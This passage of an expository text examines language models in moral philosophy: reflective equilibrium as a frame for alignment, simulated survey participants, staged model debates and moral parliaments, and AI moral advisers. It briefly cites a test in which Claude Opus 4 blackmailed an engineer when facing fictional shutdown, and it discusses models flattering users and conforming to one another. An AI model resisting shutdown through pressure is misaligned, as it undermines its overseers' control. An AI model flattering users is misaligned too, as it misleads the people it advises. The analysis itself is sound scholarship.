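The arguments also need checking. Principle implies Aid only if giving to famine relief prevents suffering at little cost. If a language model records the step as valid without stating that premise, it adds a background theory to the pool that Maya cannot reject, because the arguments are fixed. Someone who doubts that aid works would have to notice the missing premise and add it as a separate sentence.

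The initial commitments should come from Maya. If a language model guesses them, the procedure will bring those guesses into agreement, and faithfulness will measure how well the result preserves the model's opinions rather than hers.

If a language model also did the revising, the formal model would lose its main advantage, which is that anyone can recompute each step. Language models' repairs in the counterexample game are also discouraging, since they mostly added exceptions. The formal model would not penalise such repairs, because a principle with ten exceptions still counts as one sentence. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles out of the pool, which requires somebody to decide which ones are too complicated.

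For large pools of sentences, it may work better to have a language model propose a few hundred promising theories and sets of commitments, and an ordinary program score them exactly. With 25 sentences, a person has about 850 billion possible sets of commitments to compare at each revision, far more than a computer can check in reasonable time. A poor proposal would waste only a little computing time. The scores would not show whether the language model had missed the best theory, but the version that works one sentence at a time often misses it too.

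### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

Brophy applies the method to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave in accordance with human values. He argues that developers of language models have been doing something like wide reflective equilibrium without calling it that. They start with messy human judgments in the training text, filter them, introduce organising principles, test the results and repeat the process.

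Brophy's main example is Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy thinks wide reflective equilibrium describes this method better than two simpler accounts, in which developers either program moral rules from the top down or let morality emerge from the data. Fixed rules cannot anticipate every combination of circumstances, and raw training text contains many kinds of prejudice. He cites MedEthEx, the medical program discussed earlier, as an example of the top-down approach, but the label fits badly because MedEthEx learned its rule from verdicts on cases.

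Brophy also hopes that the comparison can help justify the results. Developers mostly judge alignment by outputs, and he thinks this leaves it shallow. He points to a test in May 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario where it faced shutdown. If developers filtered their starting judgments carefully, drew on independent theories and changed their principles when the evidence went against them, people would have a reason beyond good behaviour in tests to trust the resulting values.

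Brophy says that current practice falls short of this, because developers keep the constitution fixed and adjust the language model to fit it. In the formal model, that is equivalent to carrying out only the step that revises commitments. If Tom has to treat Singer's principle as fixed and can change only his commitments, then under the paper's weights he reverses his judgments about famine relief and Lisa and accepts the principle in full. His commitments then agree perfectly with the theory, but somebody else chose it and his own judgments could not count against it. Brophy therefore wants developers to be able to revise the principles in response to judgments about cases. He would also let a separate rule-based program supervise a language model, provided its rules likewise carry great weight but remain open to change.

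Developers can rewrite a constitution between language models. This would count as revision in Brophy's sense if they did it because they found that the constitution conflicted with considered judgments. A rewrite to avoid bad publicity would look the same from outside. To tell the two apart, people would need a record of which judgments counted against which principle and why the developers resolved the conflict as they did.

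It is also unclear whose equilibrium this would be. Maya revises her own beliefs and can say at each step whether she still finds the result acceptable. In alignment, paid raters supply many of the judgments, a company writes the principles, and training changes a system that may not hold beliefs at all. Brophy accepts that the comparison fails for consciousness, agency and genuine understanding, and offers it as a heuristic. The comparison is useful for criticising how developers choose and change principles. The claim that it justifies the resulting values is harder to defend. Coherence is supposed to justify a person's beliefs to that person, but the raters, the company and the users may each have a different equilibrium.

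## Using language models in place of survey participants

Philosophers often make claims about what most people think, for example that most people would turn the trolley in Switch but would not push the man in Footbridge. Experimental moral philosophers test such claims by surveying people, and they vary the cases to find out what the verdicts depend on. Examples include Joshua Knobe's experiments on what people call intentional and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of how the order of cases affects people's verdicts.

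Surveys are slow and expensive. Someone who has just judged Switch may judge Footbridge differently, so a careful researcher shows each person only one case. Testing the eight trolley cases on 100 people each would take 800 people, and if one description turned out to be ambiguous, the researcher would have to recruit another 100 to retest it. A language model can answer all eight in seconds, as many times as needed. Some researchers have therefore tried simulated participants, which are language models prompted to respond to a survey or experiment as a person would.

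### How a simulated survey works

Researchers usually start by writing personas, descriptions of the people the model is to represent. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, wrote one for each of 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had answered a survey about whether science describes the world as it really is. One persona was a physicist who did experimental, applied work in nuclear and particle physics and had started a PhD three years earlier. The model rated its agreement with the survey's 30 statements from 0 to 100, as the real physicist had.

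A researcher can also leave out the personas and ask a model the same question many times. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models 25 questions, 20 times each. Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so repeating the question adds almost nothing.

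The researcher compares the model's answers with answers from people. The averages may match even when the two sets differ in how widely the answers vary, which opinions go together, or whether a respondent gives the same answer twice. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, distinguish simulating one arbitrary person from simulating a representative sample. A simulated sample has to reproduce people's disagreements as well as their typical answers.

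How closely a model's answers need to match people's depends on how the answers are used. In a pilot study, the researcher uses them to find confusing questions or suggest hypotheses, then surveys people. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) quotes researchers who recommend at least this use. A bad pilot wastes some time and may lead the researcher to drop a question that people would have disagreed about. Using a model to predict what people would say is riskier, and the prediction is only as good as the model's record on similar questions. Replacing people means publishing the simulated answers as the finding. To know whether the model was right about a new question, someone would have to ask people, which is the expense the model was supposed to save.

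### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves out

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues started the debate about replacement in 2023 with *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Each prompt included a few worked examples drawn from 16 other scenarios. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. Kurt Gray, a psychologist on the team, told Axios that he had at first assumed experiments would be off limits, and then wondered whether researchers still needed to ask humans.

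*How are those AI participants doing anyway?* also checks whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the scenarios. When given the beginning of a scenario, the model produced a continuation that differed from the original. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but the model's training data could still have included discussions of the same studies.

A correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other, with 1 meaning a perfect rising line. In a made-up example, four people rate five acts from −4 (very wrong) to +4 (very good), and a model rates each act four times.

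| Act | Four people | People's average | Model's four answers | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a bicycle | −4, −3, −3, −2 | −3 | −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 |
| Forgetting to meet a friend | −2, −1, −1, 0 | −1 | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 |
| Helping a dying patient to end their life | −4, −3, +3, +4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Giving up a seat on the bus | 0, +1, +1, +2 | +1 | +2, +2, +2, +2 | +2 |
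| Returning a lost wallet | +1, +2, +2, +3 | +2 | +3, +3, +3, +3 | +3 |

The correlation between the two columns of averages is 0.99, yet the model's average is a full point too extreme for every act except assisted dying. For assisted dying, the model's average exactly matches the people's, but none of them gave that answer. A philosopher who saw only the model's ratings would think everyone was indifferent to assisted dying, when it divides people more than any other act on the list. The correlation doesn't reflect this division because it is calculated only from the averages, and it doesn't reflect the exaggeration because averages that are too extreme can still have a linear relationship with the people's averages.

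A high correlation is also easier to get when the scenarios vary widely, because a model that can tell rudeness from violence will put most of them in the right order. Philosophers mostly argue about cases that are much closer together, such as Switch and Loop.

The same pattern appeared in real data. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes work by Matthew Grizzard, who compared the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations with those of GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion's team used. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, and they used only a small part of the scale.

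Too little variation in a model's answers can also make an experiment impossible to analyse. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran GPT-3.5 through 14 psychology studies that the Many Labs 2 project had already repeated with people. They could not analyse six of the studies because separate runs of the model kept giving the same answer to questions on subjects such as politics and moral philosophy, as if those questions had a correct answer. The model reproduced the original result in three of the other eight.

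Training on more human data might help. Researchers built Centaur by further training an open model from Meta on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They say it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes this and presents counterexamples.

### Verdicts that follow the wording

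Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing. Both groups showed *omission bias*, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, but it was stronger in the models.

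A second experiment, with 490 people, confirmed this and found another bias that people did not share. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Do you turn the trolley?" and "Do you leave the trolley on its course?", so the wording would determine whether it let five people die. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more natural dilemmas, in which the human participants showed neither.

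A language model's tendency to answer no can produce a false finding in experimental philosophy. Suppose a survey asks whether you would turn the trolley in Switch, but whether you would stand back in Footbridge. Answering no means not acting in Switch but acting in Footbridge, so some of the difference between the verdicts will come from the wording. The researcher can ask every question both ways and discard verdicts that don't agree, but this would not remove omission bias, which makes a model favour inaction under either wording.

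Cheung and colleagues suspect that post-training introduced or strengthened the yes–no bias. 404 Media quotes their warning that the intuitions of laypeople and of the researchers who develop models "can be a bad guide to moral AI". If they are right about post-training, companies that train models to be more agreeable assistants may also make them worse stand-ins for the public.

### Simulating philosophers

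Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's results were among the most encouraging. The scores of GPT-3.5's simulated physicists differed from those of real physicists by an average of 8.4 points out of 100 per statement, and its simulated philosophers differed from real ones by 8.9. As in the human survey, the simulated physicists were more inclined than the simulated philosophers to believe that science describes reality. Newer models did no better. For physicists, the gap was 8.6 points with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5-nano.

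The philosophers' personas included their stated position in the debate, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. The physicists' personas did not, which makes that result more impressive. But the match was often poor for individuals, and the largest gap on a single statement was about 25 points. Real physicists' answers also varied more, with a standard deviation 14.7 points larger on average than that of the simulated physicists. On many statements real people's scores were spread evenly over the scale or piled up at one end, while the model's formed a bell shape around a middle value. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera take the overlap between the two ranges on every statement as a sign of close resemblance, but almost any set of moderate answers would overlap with answers this varied.

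The simulated respondents were also more consistent than the human ones, seldom agreeing both with statements that support scientific realism and with statements that oppose it. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark, provocatively, that if coherence measures the strength of a philosophical position, machines may be better philosophers than humans. But a simulation is meant to reproduce human answers, so the extra coherence is an error.

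*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) covered philosophy much more widely, including ethics. It used the published answers of 277 professional philosophers to 100 questions from the PhilPapers survey, on subjects from free will to abortion. Each persona listed a philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. Shi and Haupt tested seven models, including one they had made by further training another of the seven.

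On the average question, the philosophers' answers had between 1.4 and 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, but on ten questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher. The models' answers to different questions were also more closely related than the philosophers' answers were. Six underlying dimensions accounted for 28% to 34% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 22% for the philosophers.

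Much of the remaining variety came from stereotypes. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap was 69 points. GPT-5.1 almost always linked the philosophy of biology with the "biological view" of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism, apparently because the two names are similar. The full survey found no significant link. The models did correctly predict that most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists.

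The models' errors were largest on religion, and larger on applied ethics than on most subjects. The typical error was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for capital punishment, compared with 0.11 for whether other people have minds, which hardly any philosopher denies. Simulated panels are therefore least reliable on the contested questions for which someone would want a panel.

Some of the uniformity may come from the study's design. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, and two philosophers with the same training get nearly the same persona even if they disagree widely. The real philosophers also left 81% of the questions unanswered, far more than any model did, which makes it harder to compare philosophers and models on how their answers to different questions relate.

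### Attempts to restore the variety

Shi and Haupt tried to fix one of the smaller models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. They used 3,434 pairs of answers to train the model to prefer a philosopher's real position over its opposite (for example, "accept" over "reject"). By one measure, the pattern of correlations between questions came 60% closer to the human pattern. But the variance fell by a third, and the model now gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 15 questions. The simulated philosophers also disagreed less about abortion than before.

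Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer an explanation of why accuracy and variety pull apart. Suppose that 70% of some group would permit abortion in every case, and a model has to guess the view of a member about whom it knows nothing more. If it answers "permit" with probability *q*, its chance of being right is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*)

If 70% of people answer "permit", a model that guesses "permit" 70% of the time will match a randomly chosen person's answer 58% of the time. A model that always guesses "permit" will match it 70% of the time, so the most accurate strategy never gives the minority's answer. This argument doesn't apply to pretraining, where a model does best by giving each continuation its true probability. It applies better to post-training, at least where raters reward the answer most of them like. It also applies to a researcher who sets the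 temperature to 0 and records only the most probable answer.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared people simulated by 28 language models with real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 questions about their attitudes. A simulated person's view on one issue predicted their views on the others much better than a real person's did.

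Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same on three US surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated people as among real ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model they tested, was the furthest off, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

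Bang and colleagues showed that the obvious remedies (raising the temperature, writing longer life stories, or reminding the model that real people hold mixed views) weaken the correlations mostly by making the answers more random. When people in one of the surveys answered the same questions again ten days later, they changed sides on 8% of them. With these remedies, simulated people running on one of the models changed sides on 15% to 18%, so a researcher who relied on them would report changes of mind that never happened.

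Bang and colleagues instead give each persona its own lasting traits. A persona might pay very little attention to politics, care a lot about tradition, and be noticeably more liberal on taxes than others with similar general politics. A program then adjusts the totals to match published poll results. At a given level of consistency, this method came closer to the pattern of correlations in human answers than any of the six alternatives, for both open models and all three surveys. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

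The method draws the personas' peculiarities at random from a distribution that the researchers chose, so it can produce a realistic amount of disagreement without showing what people actually disagree about. It also needs poll results from real people, and nobody has polled the public on Narrow Bridge. Even the improved personas overreacted to wording. When a survey presented an issue in the style of a news story, people's views on it moved by about 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary personas on one model moved by 0.64, and the improved ones by 0.39 to 0.48. Experimental philosophers often want to know how much wording matters, and a simulation would exaggerate its effect several times over. Bang and colleagues say that a simulated public is no substitute for a survey.

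### What people think and what is right

Even a perfect simulation of survey participants would only tell a philosopher what people think, not whether they are right. In 1971, a survey would probably have shown that most people regarded giving to famine relief as generous but optional. Peter Singer knew this was the common view and argued that it was wrong.

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, a model that favours inaction more than most people do (a stronger omission bias) might be closer to the truth, although it would still simulate those people badly. The habit of answering "no" can't be defended this way, because no plausible moral theory makes the right act depend on whether the question is worded in terms of acting or refraining.

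Patel and colleagues studied reasonableness, a concept that mixes the two questions. When a court asks whether a shop took an unreasonably long time to clean up a spill, it may mean longer than shops usually take or longer than they should take. The models' answers were often close to people's, though on 20 of the 25 questions their spread was significantly different, and usually narrower. But when asked how many days a government may reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation, the median person said 10 and the median model answer was 90. The model answer is a badly wrong prediction of public opinion, but neither median settles whether 90 days is too long, which is a question about liberty and the purposes of detention.

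Surveys can still bear indirectly on what is right. If people's verdicts on Footbridge change with the order of the cases, we have reason to trust those verdicts less. If their verdict on Loop stays the same across wordings and countries, a philosopher who relies on it is at least not relying on a personal quirk. Both arguments depend on facts about human judgment, so learning that a model's verdict on Loop changes with the wording does not yet give a philosopher reason to doubt her own. This supports Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), who replied to Dillion's team in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are in various ways indispensable to moral psychology.

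## Staging a debate among models that represent different moral views

In a staged debate, several language models, or copies of one model, each argue for a moral view and reply to one another, which respondents to a real or simulated survey don't have to do. Researchers also use debate to score arguments, with a judge picking a winner, but someone thinking through a moral question mainly wants to know the arguments for and against each view.

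### Setting up the debate

Suppose that Maya, the student torn between Singer's principle and her judgment about Lisa, inherits £10,000 and wonders how much to give to famine relief. She first chooses which views the models will represent: Singer's strong principle, a view that puts duties to one's own family first, and a view that everyone owes only a fair share of what the hungry need. No model will argue for a view she leaves out, so she should ask people who disagree with her what is missing.

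Maya then writes a persona for each view, and a short one is probably enough. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, had seven models answer 100 open-ended questions from real users on subjects like religion, gender politics and economic systems. The personas ranged from none at all to a 150-word life story, and a program measured how much the opinions differed in meaning. One sentence giving an occupation produced most of the gain in diversity, and adding a name, age, race, gender and location sometimes reduced it. Raising the temperature or asking for diverse perspectives barely increased diversity. However, Yao's personas described people rather than moral theories, and the measure could reward irrelevant opinions.

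What the persona contains matters more. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) built personas from the considerations that real people said they cared about in a survey, leaving out the policies they preferred. The model had to work out its verdict from those considerations. Maya can likewise describe why family duties matter without telling the model to oppose giving.

Yao's group discussions offer a sensible pattern for the turns. Five personas each answered independently, then spoke twice more with the whole discussion visible to them. The independent round records each speaker's position before the others could influence it. Flechtner used two rounds and randomised the speaking order within each.

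Finally, Maya decides how the debate will end. The speakers can seek a consensus or vote, or she can just collect their arguments. Yao found that telling models to seek agreement narrowed the range of opinions, but telling them to disagree did not widen it compared with a neutral instruction.

### The moral parliament

Maya may still be unsure which view is right after the debate, but she has to do something with the money. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to your credence in it (how likely you think it is to be true). The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide.

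Say that Maya's credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that each view rates her options from 0 to 10.

| View | Credence | Keep it all | Give half | Give it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family duties | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Strong principle | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Fair share | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Share of first choices | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Credence-weighted score | | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.2 |

If each delegate votes for its first choice and the option with the most votes wins, Maya keeps the money. If she multiplies each view's scores by her credence in that view and adds up the results, she gives half. Counting first choices ignores that, on the family view, giving half is nearly as good as keeping everything. The weighted score takes this into account, but it assumes that a point on one view's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. If family duties are four times as weighty as Maya assumed,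 that view's scores become 40, 32 and 0, and keeping the money wins by 20 to 19.5. Philosophers have no widely accepted way to compare the scales of different moral theories.

Newberry and Ord look for a compromise that does not need the comparison. Their delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, the family delegates can expect

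0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.6

on their own scale. Giving half for certain is worth 8 to them, so they prefer it. It is also better than the lottery for the strong principle's delegates (5 against 4) and for the fair-share delegates (10 against 3.8). All 100 delegates therefore vote to give half. Multiplying one view's scores by four makes no difference, because the delegates compare only numbers on their own scale. Newberry and Ord then count the votes in the ordinary way, so that an option with two supporters can't win by luck. They can mislead the delegates about this because the delegates are imaginary.

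Language models could play the delegates, but the result would depend on how accurately they stated their views' interests. If, on the family view, giving half is really worth only 6 and the lottery is worth 6.2, the family delegates should refuse the deal. If an accommodating model reported that giving half was worth 8, the delegates would agree unanimously.

Majority voting among the delegates can produce cycles. Suppose three theories have a third of the delegates each. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the verdict depends on which pair of options is up for a vote. Deciding all of a person's choices in a single vote would prevent this, but nobody could carry out a vote on a whole life. Newberry and Ord also admit that real parliaments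 differ from one another in almost every respect, so there is no accepted set of rules to copy. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses formal bargaining theory instead.

Maya can use a parliament's vote to decide how to act while she is unsure which theory is true, but the vote is not evidence for any of the theories. If the debate turns up a good objection to the family view, she should lower her credence in that view before she counts delegates.

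### What groups of models do with a dilemma

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, both alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies were told to work towards a consensus and discussed each case for six rounds. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Groups were more willing to endorse harming someone for the greater good. In cases of direct personal harm, such as pushing one man to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group as alone. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

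Human groups shift in the same direction, which a 2025 study attributes to closer attention to consequences. The pattern varied among models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so produced the best result, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some choices with the worst results.

A published transcript suggests one way the shift can happen. It concerns a wartime case in which an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first six ratings of handing one over are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each message after the first begins by praising the one before it. The first message, which gave the 2, already mentioned that the parent was acting under duress. Most of what follows elaborates on that point. The most prominent addition is calling the choice an act of "moral resilience", which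 describes it more kindly but gives no new reason for it.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of being in a group, because a model in a group wrote several messages before its final rating and a model alone wrote only one. A better control would let a single model keep reasoning for the same number of rounds. Yao included a similar condition, but used it to measure the range of opinions rather than their direction. When each persona spoke three times in a separate interview, the longest personas raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% compared with no personas. The increase was 46% when each answered once and 15% when five of them talked together. Seeing one another's messages seems to have reduced the differences between them. But about half the kinds of opinion that came up in interviews did not come up in discussions, and vice versa, even after allowing for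 chance. Maya would therefore benefit from interviewing her three speakers separately as well as letting them argue.

Flechtner tested whether discussion affects models the way deliberation affects people. Groups of five models considered 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had debated. Flechtner ran each topic with 11 combinations of models and three kinds of instruction, repeating each setup five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. A third of the runs had no discussion and served as a baseline. The models filled in a survey before and after, rating a list of considerations and ranking policies.

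The main metric, the Deliberative Reason Index, measures whether participants who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair of participants, it compares the correlation between their ratings of the considerations with the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. A pair whose reasons correlate at 0.8 and whose preferences correlate at 0.5 would score 0.4. Two people who disagree about everything can still score 1 if they disagree about reasons and policies to the same extent.

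In the human assemblies, deliberation raised the index by about 0.10. In the models, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, it rose by about 0.03, which was within the margin of error. The gain was largest, about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, and the index fell on contested questions such as begging in Uppsala. A program that scores how respectful and well justified a discussion is gave the models 2.94 out of 4 and a human deliberative poll 2.98, so someone judging the debates on those qualities would have missed the difference in the index.

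Simulated people disagree less than real ones, and in this study the models began with about a third as much diversity of opinion as the human assemblies. Groups that mixed models from different companies began with about half as much. The models had few differences to reconcile, so a small gain on the index is partly to be expected. Flechtner concludes that models can support people's reasoning on such questions but should not count as deliberators. The study covered public policy rather than moral theory, and its models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest.

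### Signs that a debate has gone wrong

Models often conform to a group more readily than people do, so speakers in a debate may agree out of politeness. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's answers and had a chance to revise their own. When 11 of the 12 models changed their opinions, they followed the others' answers more closely than the people had. To check for this, Maya can record each speaker's rating in private before and after the debate, then rerun the debate with only the ratings and compliments, leaving out the reasons. If the speakers still converge, she should not credit the arguments.

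Flechtner cites earlier work in which models playing assigned roles drifted back towards the opinions they give without a role. Before the debate, Maya should ask the model the question several times without a persona. If the family speaker and the Singer speaker both end near that answer, the model's default view, rather than the arguments, may have caused the agreement. She can repeat the debate with another company's model whose default answer is different. If the speakers settle near that model's default, neither result is much evidence about family duties or famine.

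**Caricatured positions.** Flechtner's personas made the models more diverse than people, with an average distance between survey answers of 27.7, compared with 18.8 in the human assemblies, but deliberation still did not improve the models' index. Deliberation had mostly brought people's policy rankings closer together, whereas it brought the models' reasons closer together without changing their rankings. This pilot had only 60 discussions on three topics, but it suggests that strong disagreement between personas is not enough. Maya can show each speech to people who hold the view, without saying where it came from, and ask whether they would sign it. She can also compare the Singer speaker with Singer's essay to catch a speaker that argues from utilitarianism when the essay does not.

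Results can change with speaking order, because whoever speaks first can set the terms for everyone else. Maya's three speakers can take their turns in six orders, so she can run each one several times. If the family view does best whenever its speaker goes first, she should treat the result as undecided and keep only the arguments.

### Simulated agreement and real agreement

A debate that passes these checks can show Maya which considerations bear on her question. The fair-share speaker might have to say who feeds the children when other people don't pay their shares, and the family speaker whether a new kitchen counts as a family duty. Maya can weigh these points herself, so it matters little that a model raised them. The debate may still miss some considerations, since models trained on similar text are likely to overlook similar things.

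The speakers' agreement is worth much less. If all three settle on giving half, Maya has learned only that a model can write a compromise in terms that suit each persona. Nobody who holds those views or depends on famine relief has accepted it. This matters most for public decisions, because many people think a policy needs the actual consent of those who will live under it.

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, uses models to mediate between real people instead of replacing them. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 people in the UK. Typically, five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as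 whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A program treats the predicted rankings as votes to select the leading statements. The participants then rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system produces revised versions for another vote.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the original. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

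The system needs a rule for combining preferences, just as Maya's parliament does. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The election uses rankings because scores would assume that people's strength of feeling is comparable, and would reward exaggeration. The designers can also choose a rule that gives minorities more influence. The machine's revised statements already did this to some extent by accident, giving minority opinions more weight than their numbers justified.

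Critics doubt that the result is deliberation. The participants never speak to one another, and Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse, not the goal of deliberation. Flechtner adds that high rankings don't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or were given a sentence vague enough for everyone to accept. Researchers could test this by measuring the participants' reasons as well as their preferences. Even so, the participants could read the statement, criticise it and vote against it, which no one can do on behalf of a persona.

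People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially those already sceptical of AI. Those who do join must still read, write and come back for each round, which limits how far the method can scale. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save participants time, but their agreement would again be simulated unless they could read the outcome and reject it.

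## Examining one's own values with an AI system that may flatter

Someone who stages a debate between AI models can simply listen, but someone who wants to examine their own conduct has to describe it, and the reply is then about them. Suppose Maya told her brother Ben that she would lend him £2,000 of her inheritance to mend his roof. A week later she gave half of the inheritance to famine relief, decided she needed the rest, and texted Ben that the loan was off. Ben says she broke a promise to her family so that she could feel good about strangers. Maya says that children's lives matter more than a roof. She wants to know whether she acted wrongly, and whether she really believes what she has been saying about famine relief.

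### Three designs for a moral adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe software that would apply a person's own values. They observe that people often fail to meet standards they already accept. A shopper who cares about hens has no time to find out which eggs are really free range, and people committed to equality still make judgments distorted by racist intuitions. The software would gather the facts and rank the options by how well they meet the user's criteria. Users who have never put their values into words could answer questions about what they think is right in various situations, and the software would work out rules from their answers, much as MedEthEx did from verdicts on medical cases.

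The "ideal observer" comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how such an observer would react. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can use all of them at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser imitates the impartiality and the consistency, but its verdicts are not meant to hold for everyone, since its advice always means "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

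Maya would therefore have to tell the adviser how much a promise to a brother weighs against children's lives, which is part of what she wants to find out. If she ranks famine relief first, the adviser may well tell her that she was right to cancel the loan. It would help a person with cruel principles just as efficiently. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the adviser could still help people towards reflective equilibrium, and that suggesting criteria they had overlooked would educate them. This would work only if users were willing to reject a recommendation and change the principle behind it. Whoever wrote the list of suggested criteria would also gain some influence over the result.

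*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an assistant that asks questions and leaves the judgment to the user. It might ask Maya whether "I'll lend you the money" was a promise, whether she checked how badly Ben's roof was leaking, and whether she would accept the same reasoning from Ben if he had cancelled a loan to her. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI must strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves if it is to improve them morally more than human teaching does. Lara rejects the main rival proposals because they disregard personal autonomy.

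A Socratic assistant depends on Maya giving it time and honest answers, and she could answer every question in her own favour. The questions can also be slanted. "Has Ben often expected you to put him first?" invites her to see herself as the injured party without making a claim she could dispute. There is little evidence of how such an assistant would work in practice. According to the interview in Nautilus, nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara.

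Maya can start using a general chatbot just by sending it a message. It can imitate either of the other designs if she gives it a list of principles or tells it to ask questions only, but most people probably just describe what happened and ask what it thinks. The chatbot then has only one side of the story and has to guess at their values. Its answer may change from one conversation to the next, and its post-training has favoured answers that people like.

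### How far advice moves people

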